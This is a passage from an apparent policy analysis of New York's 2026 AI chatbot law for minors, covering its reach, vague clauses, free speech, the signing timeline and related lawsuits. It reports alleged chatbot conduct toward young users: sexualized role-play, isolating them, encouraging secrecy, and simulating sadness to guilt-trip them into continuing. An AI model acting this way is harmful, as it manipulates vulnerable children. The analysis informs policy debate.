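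The law doesn't specify whether damages would go to an injured child's family. Bloomberg Government described the attorney general as bringing cases "on behalf of harmed users", but Article 48 gives those users no power to make her bring one.

### Whom the law would have protected

Article 48 applies to users only while they are physically in New York, regardless of where they live. Adam Raine and Sam Nelson lived in California, Sewell Setzer in Florida and Juliana Peralta in Colorado. Even if the law had been in force when they died, it would not have covered their conversations at home.

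Companies may make the same changes nationwide to avoid running a separate chatbot for one state. But Article 48 does not require this, and several of its restrictions would be unpopular enough to give companies a reason to limit them to New York.

A boy in Adam's position today would depend mainly on California's law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed new rules in September 2026 that require chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit. New York lists forbidden behavior for companies, whereas California also examines how they test for danger. California's approach might be better at catching problems that nobody thought to list, but it depends heavily on the quality of the audits.

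Nina, the girl from Saratoga County, lived in New York, and clauses (a), (j) and (l) might all have applied to the role-play and isolation her lawyers alleged, depending on what the chatbots wrote. Her case is therefore a better test of the law than the more famous ones.

The law covers adults until they pass an operator's age check. Nelson was 19 when he died. If he had lived in New York under Article 48 and had never passed a check, OpenAI could not lawfully have provided a chatbot that facilitated his unlawful drug use. If he had passed one, Article 48 would not have protected him. The same would be true of Zane Shamblin and the other adults whose lawsuits Common Sense Media cited to legislators.

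The exemptions for narrow tools should not reopen the gap for minors, because a homework tool that could move from geometry to a student's private thoughts, as ChatGPT did with Adam, would not qualify. But the condition that a tool be "unable to respond" on other topics is hard to meet, because developers often build narrow tools on general models, and determined users can sometimes get those tools to discuss something else. A company may have to show that its restrictions work in practice, and it is unclear whether an occasional lapse would disqualify its tool.

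### Where conversation ends and forbidden behavior begins

Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on data protection and AI governance, said several categories in the law are broadly worded or undefined. She told the Associated Press that this raises the question of "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

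If a student asks whether her essay is any good, the chatbot could answer that the opening is clear and the second paragraph needs evidence. That is probably safe, because clause (c) covers only opinions framed as the chatbot's own. "I loved it" would be a personal opinion, and also flattery if the essay is poor. Careful phrasing can therefore solve some of the problem, and might even improve the feedback.

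Emotional questions are harder. Clause (e) forbids unprompted questions about a user's emotions that go beyond a direct response. Suppose a boy asks for help with chemistry and adds that this has been the worst week of his life. A kind adult would ask whether he was all right. A company could reasonably argue that the boy had prompted that question, but its lawyers might still advise it to have the chatbot answer only the chemistry question, which would be a perverse result for a law meant to prevent suicides.

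Supporters can reply that the attorney general has the power to write clearer rules and little reason to sue over an expression of concern. Consumer law has long relied on broad words such as "deceptive", whose meaning courts and regulators have worked out over time. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group that campaigned for the bill, reported that more than 300 New York mental health practitioners had endorsed it. Their support suggests that people who treat distressed teenagers did not see the emotional restrictions as a reason to oppose the bill, although it gives companies no guidance on how to program their chatbots.

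Gluck's criticism is fair and applies mainly to clauses (b) to (f). The bans on sexual content, promoting suicide and encouraging secrecy are much easier to understand, and are also the most closely related to the deaths.

### Tutoring and the age limit

In its July 1 letter asking Hochul to veto the bill, CCIA (2026) warned that the bill would "effectively eliminate AI tutoring with adaptive personalization", along with creative writing and special education tools that use emotional engagement to motivate students. CCIA was partly criticizing wording that legislators had already removed, but its point about tutoring also applies to the final law.

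A tutoring program needs to remember what a student found difficult last week. Clause (f) forbids that only if the difficulty is a health matter or "personal to the user". Trouble with fractions probably isn't personal, but dyslexia very likely counts as health information. CCIA's warning is therefore strongest for special education students, because they may benefit most from a program that remembers their needs.

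The law does not stop a chatbot from explaining algebra, giving practice questions or correcting an essay. Supporters want it to cover chatbots used for schoolwork because those conversations can easily turn into something else. When the Legislature passed the bill, Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media said that chatbots can quickly turn from "a homework helper to a sexualized relationship or even a suicide coach". But the law would affect every student who uses a chatbot for homework, including those whose conversations never turn personal. Exempting school-supervised tutors with working safeguards might have reduced protection only slightly.

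CCIA also proposed that the law protect only children under 13, in line with federal privacy rules. The group correctly argued that older teenagers use the internet differently, but that limit would have excluded Adam and Sewell, and Juliana once she turned 13. Supporters who justified the law by those deaths could hardly have accepted it.

The group's warning that teenagers may turn to foreign or underground companion apps is harder to dismiss. The attorney general can sue a company based abroad, but collecting money from it or making it obey would be harder. Some teenagers will probably find such apps. How many do will depend partly on how much teenagers dislike the restricted chatbots, which nobody will know until the law has been in force for a while.

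### Free speech

A company that challenged Article 48 would probably rely on the First Amendment. The law restricts chatbots because of what they write, and courts are usually suspicious of laws that single out speech for its content. In 2011 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. The Setzer case left unsettled whether a chatbot's output is speech at all.

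If chatbot output is speech, courts may uphold some clauses and strike down others. The state would struggle to justify a complete ban on opinions and compliments, which are lawful from almost anyone else. It could defend the ban on posing as human as a rule against deception. Its position on sexual content is stronger because the Supreme Court in 2025 allowed age verification laws for pornography sites, a decision that Masnick and Gellis criticize on the technology site Techdirt.

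Courts have recently split over social media laws. In October 2026 a federal appeals court let Georgia enforce its age verification law after finding that the trade group NetChoice had not shown it was likely to win, according to Law360's *11th Circ. Says Ga. Can Enforce Social Media Age Check Law*. Another appeals court had sided with Ohio in June. But in February a federal judge blocked Virginia's default limit of one hour a day for users under 16, according to Kalau (2026), *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit*. These decisions do not bind New York's federal courts, and they concern access to social media rather than the words a chatbot produces.

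Foster (2026) reports in *NetChoice Sues New York* that NetChoice sued the state in November over a law requiring warning labels on social media. Dickerson (2026) reports in *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids' online laws* that it has also sued to block the SAFE for Kids Act. Neither suit is about Article 48, the chatbot law, but the second could affect it because Article 48 relies on the SAFE for Kids Act for its age checks.

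The drafters seem to have prepared for this. If the SAFE rules are not in effect, operators must keep using Article 48's interim standards, so a victory for NetChoice would not end age checks for chatbots. The law also provides that if a court strikes down one part, the rest survives, so a judge could reject the ban on flattery and leave the bans on promoting suicide and encouraging secrecy in force.

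## From the Legislature's vote to the signature, June to October 2026

Hochul signed the chatbot bill in the form the Legislature had passed. LaCasse identified the signed bill as Senate print 9051B and Assembly print 10379C, the versions the two houses approved on June 4 and 5. The deaths that supporters cited therefore did not change the bill's wording after the vote, though they may well have helped persuade her to sign.

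Hochul issued an approval memorandum with the law, but none of the coverage describes its contents. The memorandum could record an agreement to amend the law later.

### How the bill reached Hochul's desk

After the Assembly vote on June 5, Bloomberg Government reported that the bill "now goes to" the governor, a common shorthand among journalists. After passage, a New York bill reaches the governor only when the Legislature formally delivers it. The Legislature usually delivers bills in batches over the rest of the year, after consulting the governor's staff.

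The governor's deadline to act on a bill starts when the Legislature delivers it to her. While the Legislature is in session, she has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill, and if she does neither, it becomes law without her signature. After the final adjournment, she has thirty days, and a bill she has not signed by then dies. Legislators go home in June but normally leave the session formally open until the end of the year, so the ten-day limit applies to most bills signed in the fall.

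No public account gives the date the chatbot bill was delivered to Hochul, and the history on FastDemocracy (2026) stops at the amendment of June 1. Hochul signed the bill on Wednesday, October 28, so under the ten-day limit it reached her no earlier than Friday, October 16. Even a thirty-day limit would put delivery in late September at the earliest.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 4 and 5, 2026 | The Senate and then the Assembly pass the bill |
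| July 1 | The trade group CCIA asks Hochul to veto it |
| September 10 | California announces new chatbot and social media laws for children |
| October 14 | Eight states sue OpenAI |
| October 16 or later | The Legislature delivers the bill to Hochul (estimated from the ten-day limit) |
| October 28 | Hochul signs it as chapter 368 |
| November 3 | Election day |
| January 1, 2027 | The law takes effect, according to its text |

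Hochul had no deadline for most of the 145 days between the Assembly vote and the signature. Throughout that time, her staff could study the bill and anyone could lobby her about it. The long wait is not evidence that she had doubts, since she acted on many bills even later in the year in 2025. At the end of a single week that December, she signed 73 bills and vetoed 49, according to WAMC's *New rules for NY prisons, artificial intelligence*.

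### The signed text and the approval memorandum

A New York governor has to sign or veto an ordinary bill as a whole. If she wants changes, she can negotiate them with the sponsors, sign the original text and rely on the Legislature to pass a second bill with the agreed changes. The second bill is called a chapter amendment because each new law becomes a numbered chapter of that year's laws.

The signed text appears to match the June print exactly. Bot Mutiny quoted from the law two days after the signing, and its quotations agree with the print that the New York State Senate had published by August. Both contain an odd phrase about destroying any algorithm "trained in" unlawfully obtained data. No chapter amendment has appeared.

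The main reason for caution is that Bot Mutiny did not read the approval memorandum, which the Senate's page lists as "approval memo.6". In such a memorandum, the governor explains why she signed a bill and often records changes that the sponsors have promised to make.

If that number is a running count for the year, Hochul had written only about six memoranda for some 368 new laws, so she must have had a particular reason to write this one. An agreed amendment is an obvious possible reason, but she may also have wanted to explain her support for a prominent law or note a legal concern.

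If there is an agreement, it could well involve the start date. The law's text gives January 1, 2027, as do Yanes, LaCasse and the Associated Press. Bot Mutiny found a news report that gave June 1, 2027, but could not reconcile that date with the text. According to Stanciuc, the governor's office said only that the rules would apply "in the coming months", which is oddly vague for a date nine weeks away.

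A five-month delay would be an ordinary concession to companies that have to build age checks, but the reporter may also have made a mistake. Either way, Hochul could not move the date with a memorandum. The Legislature would have to vote on the change, and its next regular session opens in early January, just after the law takes effect. Companies therefore have to plan for January 1 unless legislators return early.

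Hochul and the sponsors have said nothing publicly to suggest that a particular case led her to seek any change to the bill, and a later start would not make the amendment a response to the deaths.

### The RAISE Act

Supporters had reason to fear that Hochul would seek changes. The year before, she had negotiated over another AI bill that Alex Bores sponsored in the Assembly, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. It deals with severe risks from the most advanced AI models, such as their use in developing nuclear weapons.

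On December 12, 2025, roughly 150 parents wrote to Hochul asking her to sign that bill "as passed". Some of them had "lost children to the harms of AI chatbots and social media", according to the letter, which the Tech Oversight Project (2025) published. They stressed a provision that they said would make a company hold back a model with a catastrophic flaw until it fixed the flaw. Their first example of such a flaw was encouraging minors to harm themselves.

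That example stretched the bill's purpose, which was to address far larger disasters. But it shows that the parents hoped for a rule that would keep a dangerous product from reaching children.

Industry lobbyists pushed Hochul to remove the provision that barred developers from deploying a model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and she agreed, WAMC reported. They also argued that state laws should be uniform, and the negotiated version moved closer to California's SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*. Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, a week after the date on the parents' letter.

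The final law was still substantial. Companies must report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of identifying them, and they can face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The sponsors also won some stronger reporting rules in the final talks. Bores said the sponsors had defeated "last-ditch attempts from AI oligarchs to wipe out this bill". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, also praised the law. For the parents it was at best a partial success, because Hochul had given up the provision they had singled out.

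On June 5, the day the Assembly passed the chatbot bill, Sacha Haworth, executive director of the Tech Oversight Project, said that Hochul should sign it, "and she should sign it as passed" (Tech Oversight Project, 2026). Haworth also said that technology companies had killed or gutted chatbot safety bills "in state after state" that year. More than 20 organizations had endorsed New York's bill by then.

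### Why Hochul may have asked for less this time

Leaving aside whatever is in the memorandum, Hochul treated the two bills quite differently. This may be partly because legislators had already made the most important concession to business in May, before they voted, when they removed injured users' right to sue.

Hochul had shown little enthusiasm for expanding liability. WAMC reported that in December, the same month she signed the RAISE Act, she vetoed for the fourth time a change to the state's wrongful death law, after business groups opposed it. The change would have let bereaved families recover damages for grief. New York law largely limits them to financial losses, which are usually small when the person who died was a child.

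Hochul might also have resisted a chatbot bill that allowed private lawsuits, but this is a guess, because she has not commented on the provisions that legislators dropped. Together, the two decisions leave bereaved New York families with much less than the January version of the bill offered. They cannot sue under Article 48, and they could recover little for their grief in an ordinary wrongful death case.

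Lobbyists against the RAISE Act could point to a California law and to one provision they wanted removed. The chatbot bill's opponents objected more broadly. The Business Council had called an earlier version "fundamentally flawed" and said no amendment could make it meet its goals without serious damage to the state's innovation economy. CCIA wanted a veto, which was harder to grant because Hochul would have had to reject a children's safety bill that every voting legislator had supported and that the attorney general had helped write.

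### The campaign by parents and industry

Hochul's office did not commit in June to signing the bill. Her spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, told Bloomberg Government that the governor would review it and that she had first proposed "first in the nation guardrails" for chatbots in 2025.

By the time of the vote, people were already citing the deaths to explain the bill. Pluribus News' *New York lawmakers expand chatbot protections for kids* described it as a response to reports of suicides and other harms. According to Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, the sponsor's memo also describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users abandon them and make the users feel guilty so that they keep talking. This behavior can harm a child who is never at risk of suicide, and it is a reason for the law regardless of how any lawsuit ends.

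Adam Raine's parents campaigned for the law, and his mother, Maria, went to Albany in May. It is less clear what they did between June and October, but a parent's account did reach Hochul, who shared a California mother's letter at the signing. That letter is the best evidence that a death influenced Hochul's decision to sign.

The letter's importance depends partly on when it arrived, which Hochul did not say in the remarks that reporters quoted. If she read it in the summer, it may have helped persuade her. If it came in October, she may have already decided and chosen it to explain the law to the public. It could have sincerely moved her in either case.

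After the signing, the Raines said the loss of their son "did not need to happen", Brinsa reported. Hochul made a similar claim about incidents "that should have been prevented". Both statements assume an answer to the question of causation, which is still before the court in California.

Opponents kept objecting after the vote. CCIA had argued in June that the bill conflicted with Article 47, and on July 1 it asked for a veto. Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, has called the law deeply flawed and says companies may have to restrict tutoring tools, homework help and coding assistants.

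Technology companies were also lobbying in other states. In September, McQue (2026) reported for NPR in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that companies were trying to get such laws written to exempt some of their key products. There is no public evidence that Google wrote New York's exemptions for narrow tools, which legislators had settled by June 1. Judging by the text alone, industry gained nothing between the vote and the signature.

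### California's September laws

On September 10, before Hochul signed New York's law, Governor Gavin Newsom's office announced that he had signed new California laws on chatbots and social media for children. The chatbot law, SB 1119, had passed the Assembly on August 31. LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) lists it under the title "Companion chatbots: children's safety". LaCasse gave its number as SB 3001, which is the number of a Hawaii bill mentioned in the same article.

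SB 1119 gives a company a process to point to in its defense, Brinsa noted, whereas New York's list of prohibitions does not.

During the RAISE talks, lobbyists used a California law as the model for softening New York's bill. They could have made the same argument with SB 1119 in the fall of 2026. If they did, it had no visible effect, because the text Hochul signed still takes the opposite approach to California's.

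California may have affected the timing instead. Newsom's office promoted his laws as the strongest in the nation, and Bores called his own "the strongest law in the country" on the subject at the New York signing. Hochul had boasted of being first with chatbot rules in 2025 and may not have wanted to fall behind. But governors sign bills in the fall anyway, and she did not mention California in her quoted remarks.

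### The eight states' lawsuits against OpenAI

On October 14, two weeks before the signing, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI. They accuse the company of breaking consumer protection laws by harming children and deceiving adults, according to the Associated Press report on ABC News. Florida had sued the company in June.

One activist quoted in that report called the suits "the most significant coordinated state action ever taken against an artificial intelligence company". No court has ruled on the allegations.

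These cases require different proof from the Raines'. The Raines have to show that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in their son's death, while a state suing over deception can generally win by showing that a company misled the public about its product, even if no one can establish what caused any particular death. The outcome will depend largely on what OpenAI told parents about safety and what it knew at the time.

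New York's attorney general could already sue a company for deceiving consumers. Article 48 gives her a simpler way to sue in cases about minors, because encouraging a child to keep secrets will be unlawful whether or not the company promised that its chatbot was safe.

The lawsuits almost certainly made the signing more newsworthy, and several reporters mentioned them in covering it. They cannot have shaped the bill, which legislators had finished four months earlier. They might have sped up its delivery, since the earliest probable delivery date, October 16, was two days after the states sued. Only the timing suggests this, and neither Hochul nor the sponsors have publicly confirmed a link.

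### The election

Hochul signed the bill six days before voters decided whether to reelect her. Bloomberg Government had reported in June that she was making control of large technology companies a central part of her campaign. A signing ceremony about children's safety suited that message, and signing the bill carried little political risk because it had passed unanimously.

The election explains when Hochul signed the bill better than why she signed it. Governors can usually influence when a bill reaches them, so she probably had considerable choice over which week to sign it. She held the ceremony before the election, although she could have waited until December, as she had with the RAISE Act.

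The bill's fixed start date of January 1 was also a practical reason not to wait. If Hochul had signed the bill in late December, companies would have had only a few days to introduce age checks and remove a dozen kinds of behavior from their chatbots. LaCasse called even the nine weeks they got "a short turnaround". Both reasons could have played a part, but Hochul has not publicly explained her timing.

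### Preparations for January 1, 2027

Attorney General Letitia James could start writing rules as soon as Hochul signed, but the law does not require her to. As of October 30, Bot Mutiny had found no rules, enforcement actions or court decisions under the law, and none had become public by early December.

New York agencies must normally give the public at least 60 days to comment on a proposed rule. With less than a month left, Attorney General James could have new rules in place on January 1 only by using emergency powers. Eleven of the twelve prohibitions do not depend on her rules, but clause (h) will have no effect until she issues them. That clause covers other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors only if she has identified them in regulations.

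Age checks can begin without new rules because the law contains interim standards for them. Operators have less guidance on what their chatbots may write, and for now they are relying on outside analysts.

The Future of Privacy Forum, the nonprofit where Justine Gluck works, has given examples of cases where the law is hard to apply, which Brinsa passed on. A chatbot that told a child "I'm proud of you for telling me that" might be offering encouragement or breaking the rule against flattery. In another example, a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar that contains peanuts. The law may bar the chatbot from using what it learned the day before to warn the child.

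A company could reduce the second problem by having its chatbot give every user a general allergy warning, which requires no memory. That would work for peanut allergies but less well for dangers specific to one child.

A lawsuit against Article 48 is possible. Tech:NYC has said that the law's vague language raises First Amendment concerns, but there is no public sign that it or anyone else has sued. Brinsa advised companies not to base their plans on a lawsuit that may never be filed.

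No large chatbot company has publicly described a version of its product for New York. OpenAI's parental controls and Character.AI's limits on teenagers both date from the fall of 2025, before Gonzalez introduced the bill. Companies may be working on changes privately, or waiting to learn whether the law's start date will change.
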